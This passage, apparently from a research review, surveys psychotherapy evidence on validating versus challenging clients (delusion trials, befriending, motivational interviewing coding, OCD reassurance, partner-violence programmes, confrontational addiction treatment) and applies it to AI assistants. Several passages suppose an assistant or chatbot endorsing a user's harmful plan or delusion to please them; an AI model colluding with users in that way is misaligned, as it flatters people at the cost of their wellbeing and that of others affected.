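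Four of the seven clients in the confrontation group, and none in the modification group, were more convinced of their delusions at the end of treatment than at the start. Chadwick takes this as a sign of reactance, and it may be, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Conviction can also change widely without any debate. In a 1985 study that Chadwick describes, Garety only measured two clients' conviction each week. Over ten weeks, one of them went from rating two delusions as definitely true to rating them as definitely false, apparently helped by an increase in medication. Milton and colleagues had no group that went without discussion, so they could not tell whether the four clients would have become more convinced anyway.

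The two discussions differed in several ways, including the order of the beliefs, the amount of open disagreement and the remark about being in hospital, any of which could have affected the results. The therapist in the modification group still offered other explanations and aimed to change the client's mind, so the trial compared a tactful challenge with a blunt one. It gives modest support to the tactful one.

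Clinicians have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from it. Turkington and Siddle (1998), in *Cognitive therapy for the treatment of delusions*, cite it as evidence that a collaborative style works best. They add that nobody had yet properly tested cognitive therapy for delusions. They were also unsure whether patients improve because the therapist avoids confrontation, because of particular techniques, or because patients who feel respected are more willing to take their medication.

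Chadwick's method was more openly challenging than the modification group's. He challenged the client's belief verbally, in a structured way, and then arranged a test of it against events. Chadwick and Lowe (1990), in *Measurement and modification of delusional beliefs*, report results for six clients. They used a multiple-baseline design, in which clients start treatment at different times and those still waiting show what happens without it. Two clients gave up their delusions completely, and three others became significantly less convinced of theirs. Six people are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the results suggest that a therapist can challenge a delusion without strengthening it.

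### Cognitive therapy and befriending

Milton and colleagues compared two kinds of challenge. To find out what challenge adds to friendly support, a trial needs a group that gets only the support. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Schizophrenia* lists the lack of a comparison psychotherapy among the limitations of early trials in this area. Later researchers used befriending as the comparison. In befriending, a therapist tries to respond as a good friend would. The therapist is warm and supportive, never confronts the patient, and keeps mostly to everyday topics, though patients may still bring up their fears. The therapist isn't colluding with a delusion, because a friendly conversation about everyday things doesn't endorse it.

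Sensky and colleagues (2000), in *A randomized controlled trial of cognitive-behavioral therapy for persistent symptoms in schizophrenia*, randomly assigned 90 patients with medication-resistant symptoms to cognitive therapy or befriending. Two experienced nurses delivered both treatments, which reduces the chance that one group had better therapists. Patients attended an average of 19 sessions over nine months. The assessors did not know which treatment each patient had received.

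Patients who received cognitive therapy and patients who were befriended both improved significantly. Their delusions, hallucinations, withdrawal and depression all eased. But nine months after treatment ended, only the cognitive therapy patients were still improving.

This resembles the result of Milton and colleagues, where the groups also differed only after the sessions had finished. Perhaps patients who have learned to question a belief keep doing so, while the benefit of company ends with the sessions. But the pattern is not reliable. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, found only two earlier trials comparing cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis with befriending. Neither showed a difference at the end of treatment. One favoured cognitive therapy nine months later, and the other showed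 no advantage at twelve months.

Freeman and colleagues then compared their own new therapy with befriending in 130 patients with persecutory delusions, which are unfounded beliefs that others intend to harm them. All the patients were at least 60% sure of their delusions. Nine clinical psychologists each delivered both treatments, with about 20 sessions planned over six months. At the end, conviction was 10.69 percentage points lower with the new therapy than with befriending (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 19.75).

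Freeman and colleagues describe their effects as the largest yet seen for patients with persistent delusions. They report this one as a Cohen's *d* of 0.86, where 0.8 usually counts as large. Cohen's *d* is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, in this case of scores before treatment. Participants had to be at least 60% sure of their delusion to take part, so these scores were bunched together. Their standard deviation was only about 12 points, which makes the effect look larger. In percentage points, the difference only just passes the ten-point minimum that Freeman and colleagues had decided in advance would be worth pursuing.

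It is also hard to say how much of the result comes from challenge. Depending on their problems and preferences, patients worked on sleep, worry, self-confidence, voices or reasoning. The therapists encouraged all of them to enter situations they feared without their usual precautions, to learn from experience that they were safe. Patients also got texts and phone calls between sessions. This treatment is very different from a therapist disputing what a patient believes, and it may have worked partly because the patients slept better and felt more confident.

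According to *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, many clinicians fear that responding to a delusion with empathy, or discussing it at all, will make it worse. Sensky's befriended patients got better on average, so warmth towards a person with delusions does not seem dangerous in itself. But the befrienders mostly talked about other things, so the results don't show what happens when someone listens sympathetically to hours of talk about the delusion, which is closer to what a chatbot might do.

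### Validation in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can isolate validation much better than a trial of therapy can. Kuo and colleagues summarise several. In 2011 Shenk and Fruzzetti gave students stressful maths problems and validating or invalidating comments. The invalidated students felt worse and their heart rates rose. The validated students did not feel significantly better or worse, but their heart rates fell. Two experiments on pain had clearer results in favour of validation. In one, people who received validating replies when they talked about their pain worried less than those who received invalidating ones. In the other, nurses with back pain became less frustrated and angry when an interviewer validated them, and more frustrated and angry when the interviewer did not.

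A study that compares only validation with invalidation can't show which one causes the difference, so Greville-Harris and colleagues (2016) added a neutral response. Validated participants did not differ significantly from those who got the neutral response, while invalidated participants had faster heart rates than both other groups. If that holds generally, telling people that their reactions make no sense harms them more than validating them helps.

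A 2022 experiment by Kuo and colleagues complicates this. Students imagined two situations, a mother's disappointment over exam marks and a disastrous job interview. After one, they learned that 90% of others had felt the same as they did, and after the other, that only 10% had. They rated their mood by turning a dial from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). The average rose from 4.34 to 5.46 after the invalidating 10% message but barely changed after the validating 90% message, from 4.07 to 4.21.

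Kuo and colleagues suggest that the students may have been relieved that the story was over, or interested to hear that their reaction was unusual. The manipulation was also very weak. The message stayed on the screen for ten seconds, while earlier experimenters repeated their feedback during tasks of around half an hour. Being in a minority of 10% is a mild insult at most, and might even please some people.

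Kuo and colleagues' main finding was that, among students who had more trouble managing their emotions, validation improved mood more when the strongest emotion was shame or sadness, and less when it was fear. This is plausible, since someone who is ashamed may be comforted to learn that most people would feel the same, but a frightened person may take the same message as confirmation that there is something to fear. Kuo and colleagues suggest that therapists validate shame and sadness before challenging the beliefs behind them, and perhaps challenge fear more directly.

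The evidence for this advice is thin. It rests on one statistical interaction among several analyses, with no correction for the number of tests. The participants were students imagining a rejection, and only eight of them reported anger as their strongest emotion before the validating message, too few to learn much about a user who is furious with a sister. Kuo and colleagues say the idea needs testing in therapy.

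### A validating and a challenging reply to the same client

The experiment in *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* (2026) is closer to the choice an assistant faces, because participants read a single written reply. The researchers asked 972 Hebrew-speaking adults in Israel to imagine telling a psychologist that people never really see or appreciate them, and that they react to criticism with anger, withdrawal or defensiveness. Half then read a validating reply, in which the psychologist called their reactions understandable and offered to explore the pattern together at a safe pace. The others read a challenging reply, in which the psychologist said that they reacted with "excessive intensity" and would have to stop justifying the pattern and take responsibility for it.

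Participants felt more recognised by the validating reply, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also felt less resistance to it and were more willing to continue with that therapist. But the two groups did not differ in how credible they found the therapist, how good a working relationship they expected, or how much they expected to benefit.

A further analysis suggests why the groups gave similar ratings. Readers who felt recognised tended to rate the therapist higher, and those who felt resistant tended to rate the therapist lower, so the validating reply should have scored higher on every measure. When the researchers held both feelings constant, the challenging therapist scored higher on credibility and the expected relationship. Perhaps readers gave that therapist some credit for a clear diagnosis and a plan. But the researchers did not assign anyone to feel recognised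 or resistant, so this explanation has the same weakness as the correlation in the drinking trial.

They also predicted that the choice of reply would make more difference to people with strong narcissistic traits. They measured two such traits, admiration (a tendency to seek praise and show oneself at one's best) and rivalry (a tendency to be defensive and put others down). The results did not support the prediction. People high in rivalry felt less recognised and more resistant whichever reply they read, so knowing a person's score would not have helped a therapist choose between the replies. The sample was large enough to detect small differences between the replies, but it could have missed a very small influence of personality.

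Participants also saw less difference between the replies than the researchers had intended. Eight experts rated the validating reply 4.50 out of 5 for being validating and respectful, and the challenging one 1.75. Participants rated them 3.96 and 3.59. They evidently thought a therapist could tell them some hard things and still be fairly respectful.

No participant read a challenging reply that was also warm. The challenging reply was sterner and more critical, and it gave the client less say in what happened next, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences participants minded. The experiment also measured only what they imagined they would do after reading a few paragraphs, with nothing at stake.

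### Retention, distress and belief change

The evidence that validation keeps people in treatment comes mainly from a study of 23 women, 12 of whom also had a 12-step programme. The much larger trial by Freeman and colleagues suggests that people don't always stay longest with the least demanding therapist. *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, a later analysis of the same patients, reports that those in cognitive therapy attended 19.1 sessions on average and those with a befriender 16.4, even though the therapy asked them to face situations they feared. Being able to choose which problems to work on, and in what order, may have helped.

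The evidence for kindness is better for distress. Befriended patients became less depressed in Sensky's trial, and in most laboratory experiments people felt worse or became more agitated when someone dismissed their feelings. It is less clear that validation does more than ordinary politeness, since the one experiment with a neutral response found no difference. None of these results is a reason to avoid challenging people, as long as the challenge doesn't dismiss their feelings.

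The evidence for challenge is strongest when the goal is to change a belief, provided that the therapist works collaboratively and has enough time. *Theory driven psychological therapy for persecutory delusions* tracked patients' conviction in their delusions from session to session. The group that improved most began at around 90% and was still at 80% after nine sessions, then fell to 15%. Another group started at 95% and remained above 90% after 19 sessions. Judged by its first two months, the therapy would have seemed to do nothing for either group. A single exchange with an AI assistant is far shorter, and a user who rejects a challenge at first may still accept it later.

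No therapist in these trials told clients that their mistaken beliefs were right, even when offering counselling, befriending or validating replies. Randomised research on therapists therefore has no counterpart to the agreeing reply in the birthday case. Researchers would find it hard to get ethical approval for a trial in which therapists told people with persecutory delusions that their neighbours really were plotting against them.

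## What recordings of therapy sessions show about confrontation

Most of the trials compared one style with another over a whole course of treatment. A therapist also has to decide when to challenge a client, and what to do if the client reacts badly. Researchers study these decisions by recording sessions and coding them, often remark by remark. In nearly all of these studies the therapists chose whom to confront, so the results are much better evidence of what follows a confrontation than of what it causes.

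### How researchers code a session

In research on motivational interviewing, trained raters code each remark in a recording. For *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016) coded 17 therapist behaviours, including affirming the client and asking open questions. The recordings were of 92 college students, who each had a single session about alcohol with one of eight therapists. The raters also marked what the students said as change talk, sustain talk or neither.

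Researchers then count what clients say directly after each kind of therapist remark. For example:

P(change talk | reflection) = reflections followed directly by change talk ÷ all reflections

This probability means little by itself, because some clients produce change talk whatever the therapist does. Researchers therefore compare how often change talk follows a type of remark with how often it would if the client's remarks were unrelated to the therapist's. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (2026) grouped together remarks that motivational interviewing recommends, other than questions and reflections. Change talk followed these remarks 44 times, compared with an expected 43, so they apparently did not encourage it.

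Other raters look for ruptures in the therapeutic alliance, the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. In a common system, raters divide the session into five-minute segments and look for two kinds of rupture. In a withdrawal rupture, the client gives minimal answers, changes the subject or becomes deferential. In a "confrontation rupture", the client complains about the therapist or rejects what the therapist is trying to do. "Complaint" is a clearer word for this second kind, because the client is the one confronting.

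Raters need a lot of practice. The two in *Pattern formation, ruptures, and repairs in treatments of personality disorders* (2025) trained for about 50 hours. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.84 for withdrawal and 0.69 for complaints. Some researchers instead use a method that the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes, in which clients and therapists watch their own session and rate the alliance with a dial that records one rating a second. The researchers treat the three lowest-rated stretches as ruptures, so even an excellent session has three.

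### What clients say next, and what they drink later

According to the theory of motivational interviewing, recommended therapist behaviours such as reflecting and affirming should bring out change talk, while discouraged ones such as confronting, warning and giving unsolicited advice should bring out sustain talk. The balance between the two should then predict whether the client changes. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested each step by pooling 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Most of the studies were about drinking or drug use, and three quarters of the samples were of people who had not sought treatment.

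| Link | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| Recommended behaviours and change talk | .55 |
| Recommended behaviours and sustain talk | .40 |
| Discouraged behaviours and change talk | Not significant |
| Discouraged behaviours and sustain talk | .16 |
| Change talk and later risk behaviour | About 0 |
| Sustain talk and later risk behaviour | .19 |
| Change talk as a share of both, and later risk behaviour | −.16 |

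Session length partly explains the two largest correlations, since longer sessions contain more of every behaviour being counted. When Magill and colleagues used proportions instead of counts, the correlation between recommended behaviour and change talk fell to .11.

Remark-by-remark studies avoid this problem, and they suggest that clients mostly follow the therapist's topic. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* analysed 109 sessions with heart patients. When the coach reflected something the patient had said about quitting, change talk followed 76% of the time. When the coach asked about quitting, it followed 66% of the time. When the coach asked about or reflected reasons to keep smoking, sustain talk followed 58% of the time. Someone asked why they might quit will usually give a reason, but this may not mean they are any closer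 to quitting.

The findings on praise conflict. In the student sessions, affirming was the only behaviour that both increased change talk and reduced sustain talk. But *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* found that in 66 sessions with people who had schizophrenia, nine out of ten affirming or similar remarks led only to a neutral reply. Students talking about alcohol and patients talking about antipsychotic drugs may respond differently to praise.

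Sustain talk, meaning what clients say against changing, predicts their later behaviour better than change talk does. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which includes a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, found that a drop in sustain talk mattered more for later drinking than a rise in change talk. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents. They said they didn't want to change, or couldn't, less than once every five minutes on average, yet these remarks strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. Magill, Bernstein and colleagues (2019) concluded from a preliminary meta-analysis, *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, that the type of remark matters too. These findings fit Miller and Rose's suspicion that talking about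 change may not be what produces it. Sustain talk might also predict drinking without causing it, since people who expect to go on drinking have good reason to say so.

Magill and colleagues call the discouraged behaviours harmful and want training to eliminate them, but their results only weakly support such a firm rule. If discouraged behaviour affected drinking only by producing sustain talk (clients' arguments against change), and both correlations were entirely causal, the behaviour's correlation with later drinking would be .16 × .19, or about .03. The category also combines confrontation with unsolicited advice, and Magill and colleagues note that the closely supervised therapists in these trials rarely did either. *The Language of Change* did not find that clients were more likely to argue against change after such remarks.

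Clients can also argue more while being more involved. Magill and colleagues include a 2005 study by Moyers, Miller and Hendrickson in which discouraged behaviours went with more sustain talk (*r* = .31). Moeseneder and colleagues, in the paper on their Bern interviews, cite the same study as finding that confrontation went with greater client involvement.

The pooled studies offer no more support for warmth. Therapists' empathy did not predict how clients behaved later, but nearly all the therapists scored well on empathy, so the studies can't show what happens when a therapist is cold.

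### Polcin's case for supportive confrontation

In *Reexamining confrontation and motivational interviewing* (2006), the addiction researcher Douglas Polcin argues that because motivational interviewing developed in opposition to attacks on clients, many practitioners came to overemphasise its client-centred side and neglect its directive side. He redefines confrontation as telling someone about the harm their substance use may do them, and considers this an essential part of motivational interviewing. "If you keep drinking like this, you could lose your job" would count as confrontation, even if the speaker said it kindly.

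This meaning of confrontation differs from the one used in process research, because a warning need not point out a discrepancy. It also differs from the older sense of arguing and shaming. White and Miller, who criticise the hostile tradition, recognise that direct feedback can come from compassion as well as contempt. So there is less disagreement here than the word "confrontation" suggests.

Polcin, Galloway and colleagues (2010), in *How do Residents of Recovery Houses Experience Confrontation*, describe a debate over whether confrontation breaks down denial or damages the alliance and makes clients resist. In Polcin's surveys, 80% of 323 people entering residential recovery homes had heard at least one confrontational statement about their substance use, most often from family or friends. Overall, those who had been confronted found it supportive, regardless of who had confronted them.

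In longer interviews, 38 substance users said that warnings had helped when they seemed legitimate, offered hope and practical support, and came from someone the user trusted and respected. The unhelpful warnings seemed hypocritical or openly hostile, or came in a relationship that was already full of conflict.

These surveys are good evidence that people do not experience every blunt warning as an attack, but much weaker evidence that warnings work. Everyone in the larger survey was entering a recovery home, so it left out anyone whom a warning had put off seeking help. People who have decided to stop drinking may also think more kindly of a warning than they did when they heard it. A brother who has lent someone money for years has earned a kind of trust that a counsellor or an AI assistant may not have.

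### Confronting clients who are already doing badly

In Polcin's larger survey, people who had heard a confrontational statement had used drugs or alcohol more recently than those who had not, saw greater drawbacks to being sober, and had more severe family and psychiatric problems. Confrontation could therefore be associated with bad outcomes without causing them, because people with more severe problems are confronted more often. The correlation in the 1993 drinking trial may have the same explanation, and this is the main problem with research of this kind.

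Suppose a therapist has 100 clients, half of them struggling. The therapist confronts 40 of the 50 who are struggling and only 10 of the others. Suppose confrontation has no effect, and 60% of struggling clients relapse, compared with 20% of the rest. Among the 50 clients the therapist confronted, 26 will relapse (52%). Among the 50 the therapist did not confront, 14 will (28%). A researcher who coded the recordings and compared the two groups would find that relapse was nearly twice as common after confrontation.

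An opposite bias can make confrontation look better than it is. Nearly all the Bern therapists wanted a secure relationship before they confronted anyone. If other therapists do the same, they will confront clients whose therapy is already going well. A reader usually can't tell which bias is larger, so it isn't safe to assume that the true effect of confrontation is slightly more favorable than the correlation.

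One partial solution is to compare different sessions with the same client. Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2018) did this with questionnaires that 1,210 patients and 147 therapists filled in after sessions. They looked at whether a rupture in one session affected the same patient's alliance ratings and symptoms in the next. Lasting differences between patients, such as how ill they were at the start, cannot explain changes from one session to the next. A bad week still could. For example, a patient who had just lost a job might quarrel with the therapist and then feel low about everything at the next session. To rule that out, a researcher would have to vary the therapist's behaviour deliberately, as Patterson and Forgatch did with a few clients.

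### When therapists confront

The Bern researchers have studied the timing of confrontation most closely. *Moments of tension and strain in psychotherapy* (Figlioli and Caspar, 2014) reports that earlier work found clearly better outcomes when therapists built a generally good relationship and were willing to use interventions that patients might find threatening. The best sessions included confrontation, but only marginally.

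For the Bern researchers, a good relationship is one in which the therapist works out which needs lie behind a patient's behaviour and tries to satisfy them. They call this complementarity. For example, a patient who complains at length might want someone to take the problem seriously, so the therapist would show that they do before the patient has to complain again. Confrontation tends to threaten one of the patient's needs, so the therapist has to have satisfied enough of them first.

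Figlioli and Caspar also tried to find out what good confrontations have in common. Independent raters coded three sessions from each of 80 therapies that had ended either well or badly. The group presented results in 2013 and 2014, and the two accounts partly contradict each other. *How nice is good for patients and for therapy outcome?* (Figlioli, Berger and Caspar, 2013) reported preliminary results in which successful confrontations were explicit, short and intense. In the 2014 results, they were implicit, long and weak. The later analysis also examined 20 cases in more detail, chosen for extreme outcomes and an unexpected pattern, which may have changed the results. Neither talk led to a published paper that resolves the contradiction.

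Both accounts agree that successful confrontations concerned something important to the patient, such as a goal of the therapy, and came after the therapist had been meeting the patient's needs. In the 2014 account, none of these confrontations came in the first three sessions. This thin evidence suggests that subject and timing may matter more than how forcefully the therapist speaks. A bluntness setting would let users adjust forcefulness, the one feature on which the two accounts disagree.

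### Ruptures and repairs

Laura Möseneder, who led the Bern interviews, later worked with colleagues to test some of what the therapists had told her. They rated videos of 77 therapies for confrontations by the therapist, ruptures in the alliance, and attempts to resolve those ruptures. Patients filled in questionnaires about the alliance and the outcome of the therapy.

Confrontations tended to occur together with ruptures and attempts at repair. This supports the therapists' fear that confronting a patient can strain the relationship, although therapists may also confront patients because the relationship is already strained. Across whole sessions, the link depended on how the alliance had been changing. When the alliance had recently improved, sessions with more confrontation also had more rupture. Therapists may push harder once they feel secure, or patients who feel secure may be more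 willing to object, in which case some ruptures are a sign of trust.

Patients did significantly better when their therapist used confrontation while trying to repair a rupture than when the therapist tried without it or didn't try at all. In an invented example, a therapist might say, "You told me that was fine, but you've hardly spoken since I brought up your mother. Did I upset you?" Process researchers would call this a confrontation because it points out a discrepancy between what the patient said and how the patient is behaving. It also brings the rupture into the open, which may be why it helps.

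That seems to conflict with the 2014 talk, in which successful confrontations were not about discrepancies between patient and therapist. Perhaps starting a disagreement about the relationship is risky, but it helps to name one that already exists. The result could also arise because therapists who can name a rupture without making it worse are probably better in other ways, and may try it only with patients who can tolerate it.

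Ruptures are associated with somewhat worse outcomes. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies with 301 clients and found a correlation of −.21. Another 23 studies were otherwise eligible but did not report the necessary figure, and 12 of the 18 correlations used came from the same 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. Among those young people, ruptures in the third session tended to go with less improvement in both symptoms and relationships. Ruptures in the fifteenth session still went with less improvement in symptoms, but with more improvement in relationships. Babl and colleagues warn that poor progress may lead to more ruptures.

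Patients tend to have better outcomes when ruptures in the alliance with their therapist are repaired. Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter (2011) found a correlation of .24 between repair and outcome across three studies with 148 patients, and Babl and colleagues cite a later estimate of .29. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists the main repair techniques. The therapist invites the patient to talk about the problem between them, explores and validates the patient's experience of it, and accepts at least part of the responsibility. *Testing the alliance rupture repair model on two cases* compared a successful repair with a failed one and found more acceptance, validation and curiosity in the successful case.

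None of these techniques requires the therapist to withdraw the original point. If the warm challenge offended the user in the birthday example, an assistant could apologise for how it came across and ask what hurt, while still thinking that one missed birthday is a poor reason to cut off a sister. An assistant that ended the argument by backing the plan would be giving in rather than repairing the relationship.

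It is less certain whether repair itself makes patients better. If it does, training therapists in repair should improve their patients' outcomes. An early meta-analysis found that such training helped, but *Responding to Key Process Markers* reports that a later one found no statistically significant effect. The training may have changed too little of what therapists do, or may have worked only in some kinds of therapy. Repair may also be easier with patients who are getting better.

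## Harm from colluding with clients and from attacking them

Researchers know more about the harm from attacking clients than about the harm from colluding with them, because many addiction counsellors believed that attacking clients worked and researchers could test it in randomised trials. No school of therapy recommends collusion, so it has no comparable trials. The evidence on collusion comes from studies of families, interviews and clinicians' opinions. Some harm is also harder to observe because it takes months to appear or affects someone who isn't in the room, whereas recordings can show a client arguing or going quiet within minutes of a challenge.

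### Reassurance and family accommodation

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts that frighten them, and they repeat certain acts to relieve the fear. Suppose a man drives over a bump and can't stop thinking that he has hit a pedestrian. He asks his wife, who was in the car, and feels better at once when she tells him he hit nobody. On the usual cognitive-behavioural account, this relief keeps the problem going. It rewards him for asking, so he will be quicker to ask next time, and it ends the fear before he can learn that it would have faded without an answer. He can also always wonder whether she was looking at the road, so by bedtime the doubt is back and he asks again.

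Therapists explain health anxiety in much the same way. Someone who fears cancer presses a lump, asks a partner whether it feels bigger and looks up symptoms. A clear scan brings relief for a few days, until they feel a new twinge and wonder what the scan might have missed.

The wife disagrees with her husband's fear every time he asks, so collusion doesn't have to involve agreement. After her first answer, repeating it gives him relief but no new information. A setting that made an assistant readier to dispute what users say would not help this man and might give him firmer reassurance. His wife could validate the fear without reinforcing it by saying, "I can see you're scared. I've answered that once, and I don't think answering again will help."

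Researchers call this kind of help family accommodation. *Clinical significance of family accommodation and parental psychological distress* describes relatives who fetch objects for rituals, check or clean on the patient's behalf, and change the family's routines. They hope to reduce the patient's distress and the time the compulsions take. Pellegrini, Tardivo and colleagues (2025) combined 39 studies in *Pooled frequency meta-analysis of family-accommodation (FA) in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)* and found that about 93% of caregivers accommodated at least once a week and 48% at least once a day. About 65% gave reassurance, one of the two most common forms, at least weekly.

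Families tend to accommodate more when the OCD is worse. *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* found this in all but one of 17 studies. Pellegrini and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 108 studies by Hermida-Barros and colleagues, which found a correlation of .42, and an earlier meta-analysis, which found .35. Pellegrini and colleagues' own analysis found no link with severity, but it measured accommodation as the percentage of caregivers in each study who accommodated at all. When nearly all caregivers accommodate every week, that percentage varies too little to track severity.

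Accommodation might make OCD worse, or severe OCD might leave families with little choice but to accommodate. Treatment results offer some help in deciding between these. If accommodation were the main thing keeping OCD going, patients with very accommodating families should respond worse to treatment. Hermida-Barros and colleagues found almost no difference. Treatments that teach families to stop should also work better than treatments that leave the family out, but here the meta-analyses conflict:

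| Meta-analysis | Studies | What work with the family added |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson-Hollands and colleagues (2014) | 29 | Better everyday functioning, but no greater improvement in OCD symptoms |
| McGrath and Abbott (2019), children | 37 | No significant improvement in symptoms or accommodation |
| Stewart and colleagues (2020), adults | 16 | Greater improvement in both than with individual therapy |

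In the adult studies, symptoms fell by 1.20 standard deviations with family treatment, and accommodation fell by 0.83. But accommodation also fell by 1.33 standard deviations in treatments that didn't target it. Pellegrini and colleagues therefore suggest that accommodation may be a natural response to severe OCD and do little to cause it.

That conclusion may go too far. The standard therapy, exposure and response prevention, teaches patients to face a fear without carrying out their compulsions, which can include asking for reassurance. A patient who stops asking will get less reassurance even if nobody speaks to the family. The therapy could work partly by cutting reassurance, and leave a family programme little to add. Accommodation also fell in the one study that tested medication alone, which is harder to explain this way because a drug doesn't teach anyone to stop asking. Reassurance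 probably helps to maintain OCD in some families, but the evidence for this is weaker than the account of relief and returning doubt would suggest. For health anxiety in adults, the argument rests on the condition's apparent similarity to OCD.

Families can err by accommodating OCD symptoms, but also by being hostile, as when a wife shouts at her husband to stop being ridiculous. *Family and Couple Integrated Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Adults with OCD*, the 2020 meta-analysis of adult treatment, describes a continuum from accommodation to antagonism and cites evidence that both are associated with worse symptoms and poorer functioning.

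### Neither endorsing a delusion nor arguing with it

Clinicians commonly advise one another neither to endorse a delusion nor to argue against it. If a patient said that the neighbours were pumping gas into the flat, a psychiatrist who suggested sealing the windows would be colluding, and one who insisted that there was no gas would probably start an argument. The psychiatrist could instead validate the fear and be honest about the disagreement by saying, "You must have been frightened. I'm not convinced it's gas, but I'd like to hear what you noticed."

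*How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* points out that arguing is unlikely to persuade a patient straight away. It also describes a common, stricter view that psychiatrists shouldn't discuss delusions at all, in case they collude by accident. In an earlier study of recorded outpatient consultations, patients tried to talk about the content of their delusions, but psychiatrists tended to avoid the subject because it led to disagreement. This made it harder to engage the patients.

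Some of this comes from training. According to *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, many psychiatrists learned not to respond to delusional beliefs. Others tell patients that the belief is a symptom, hoping that patients who accept that they are ill will also accept treatment. Avoiding the subject is probably easy, too. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* cites a study of 27 psychiatrists and 100 patients with schizophrenia in which only 27% of the patients brought up their delusions.

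A psychiatrist who changes the subject to avoid colluding with a patient's delusion may still be colluding in the way Deliyanidis and colleagues describe, by avoiding an awkward conversation. The patient may learn only that doctors don't want to hear about the delusion.

These studies record how psychiatrists behave, so they can't show which response makes patients worse. The trials in psychosis modestly support the advice against arguing, since tactful questioning did better than open denial. The advice against endorsing delusions rests on clinical opinion. No trial of therapists has tested whether a delusion grows stronger when someone in authority confirms it, though this is very plausible. The question has become more pressing now that some people discuss their delusions with chatbots.

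### Excuses for violence against a partner

Collusion particularly worries people who run programmes for men who have been violent to their partners. *Desistance From Intimate Partner Violence*, which draws on interviews, describes how men justify continuing their violence. Some convince themselves that what they did wasn't violence, and others say that their partner provoked them or that they were defending themselves. One survivor said that her husband didn't believe he had ever raped her, because he saw it as sex between a husband and wife. The paper treats such justifications as a barrier to change, since a man who thinks he did nothing wrong sees no reason to change.

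A programme can even give a man new excuses. In *Insight from Women on the Lived Experience of Their Partners' Referrals*, a woman called Erin, whose partner had punched her in the head and choked her, says that he compared himself with other men, who had baseball bats and punched holes in walls, and concluded that he wasn't like them.

A listener can collude through ordinary friendliness. *Researching Men's Violence Against Women as Feminist Women Researchers* reproduces part of a research interview with Charles, who had completed a programme and said he was now much less angry, though "everybody has still got it in them". The interviewer agreed and said driving was her own sore point. When Charles admitted to a couple of slip-ups while driving, she said there are idiots on the road. He then compared bad drivers to idiots with guns and said he sometimes had a little outburst. Her remarks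 were true and kindly meant, but they helped him present his anger as normal. Linehan's sixth level of validation, treating the client as an equal, carries the same risk when the therapist chooses the wrong thing to have in common.

Facilitators can question an excuse without insulting the man who makes it. In a group session transcribed in *I Am Not Taking Sides as a Female At All*, a man complains that his wife refused to go and sleep in another room, and objects that people will always judge him on his past. The facilitator asks why he didn't leave the room himself, which draws attention to the choice he had without calling him abusive.

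Men who attended a programme for partner abuse and substance use gave a similar account of what made challenge possible. In *Perspectives on Motivation and Change in an Intervention for Men*, they described their relationships with facilitators and each other as safe and non-judgemental, and said the group gave them a chance to challenge one another's views. The researchers had not yet measured whether the programme reduced abuse. *Up2U*, a review of what such programmes need, reports that poorly trained facilitators may leave harmful beliefs unchallenged or reinforce victim-blaming, and that participants may collude with each other.

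All of this evidence comes from interviews, transcripts and professional judgement, and none of it shows that men whose facilitators colluded became more violent. But part of the case against collusion doesn't depend on such a finding. The person most at risk is the man's partner, who is not in the room, so his satisfaction with the sessions doesn't show whether she is safe. The birthday user's sister is in a similar but much milder position.

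### Attack as a treatment for addiction

Attacking clients has a longer record than colluding with them. White and Miller trace it partly to Harry Tiebout, a psychiatrist who argued in the 1940s and 1950s that alcoholics hide behind psychological defences and recover only once they surrender. He suggested that therapists could speed this up by breaking down those defences.

In 1958 Charles Dederich, who had been sober for less than a year, began holding weekly meetings in California that grew into Synanon, a community run by former addicts. Its members played "the Game", a leaderless group session in which they ridiculed and verbally attacked one another. Such communities also shaved people's heads or made them wear nappies or humiliating signs. By the mid-1970s more than 500 American treatment programmes had copied Synanon.

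Hazelden, a well-known treatment centre in Minnesota, adopted a version called the "hot seat" in 1967. One patient sat in the middle while the others went through a checklist of 23 traits, 22 of which were defects. Staff stopped using it with women in the late 1970s because it seemed too harsh, and softened it for men. In 1985 Hazelden publicly disowned the old style as disrespectful and dehumanising.

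White and Miller argue that attacking clients became more dangerous as the practice spread. Synanon's members had joined voluntarily, lived in a close community and could answer back. In later programmes, staff confronted patients who could not confront them in return, including teenagers, people with severe mental illnesses and people ordered to attend by courts. A user who tells an assistant to be brutal has volunteered, but the criticism still goes only from the assistant to the user.

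Their review covers four decades of research and finds no trial in which confrontational counselling clearly worked. These randomised trials are among those that suggest harm:

| Confrontational treatment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group meant to provoke insight | Behavioural group therapy | Four times the dropout rate; no better for those who stayed |
| Showing patients film of themselves drunk | No film | 56% dropped out, against 10% |
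| Eight weeks of group therapy for 100 offenders | Routine institutional treatment | No better overall; more reoffending among those with low self-esteem |
| Daily groups for prison inmates | Usual conditions | No better on drug use, work or arrests; lower self-esteem |
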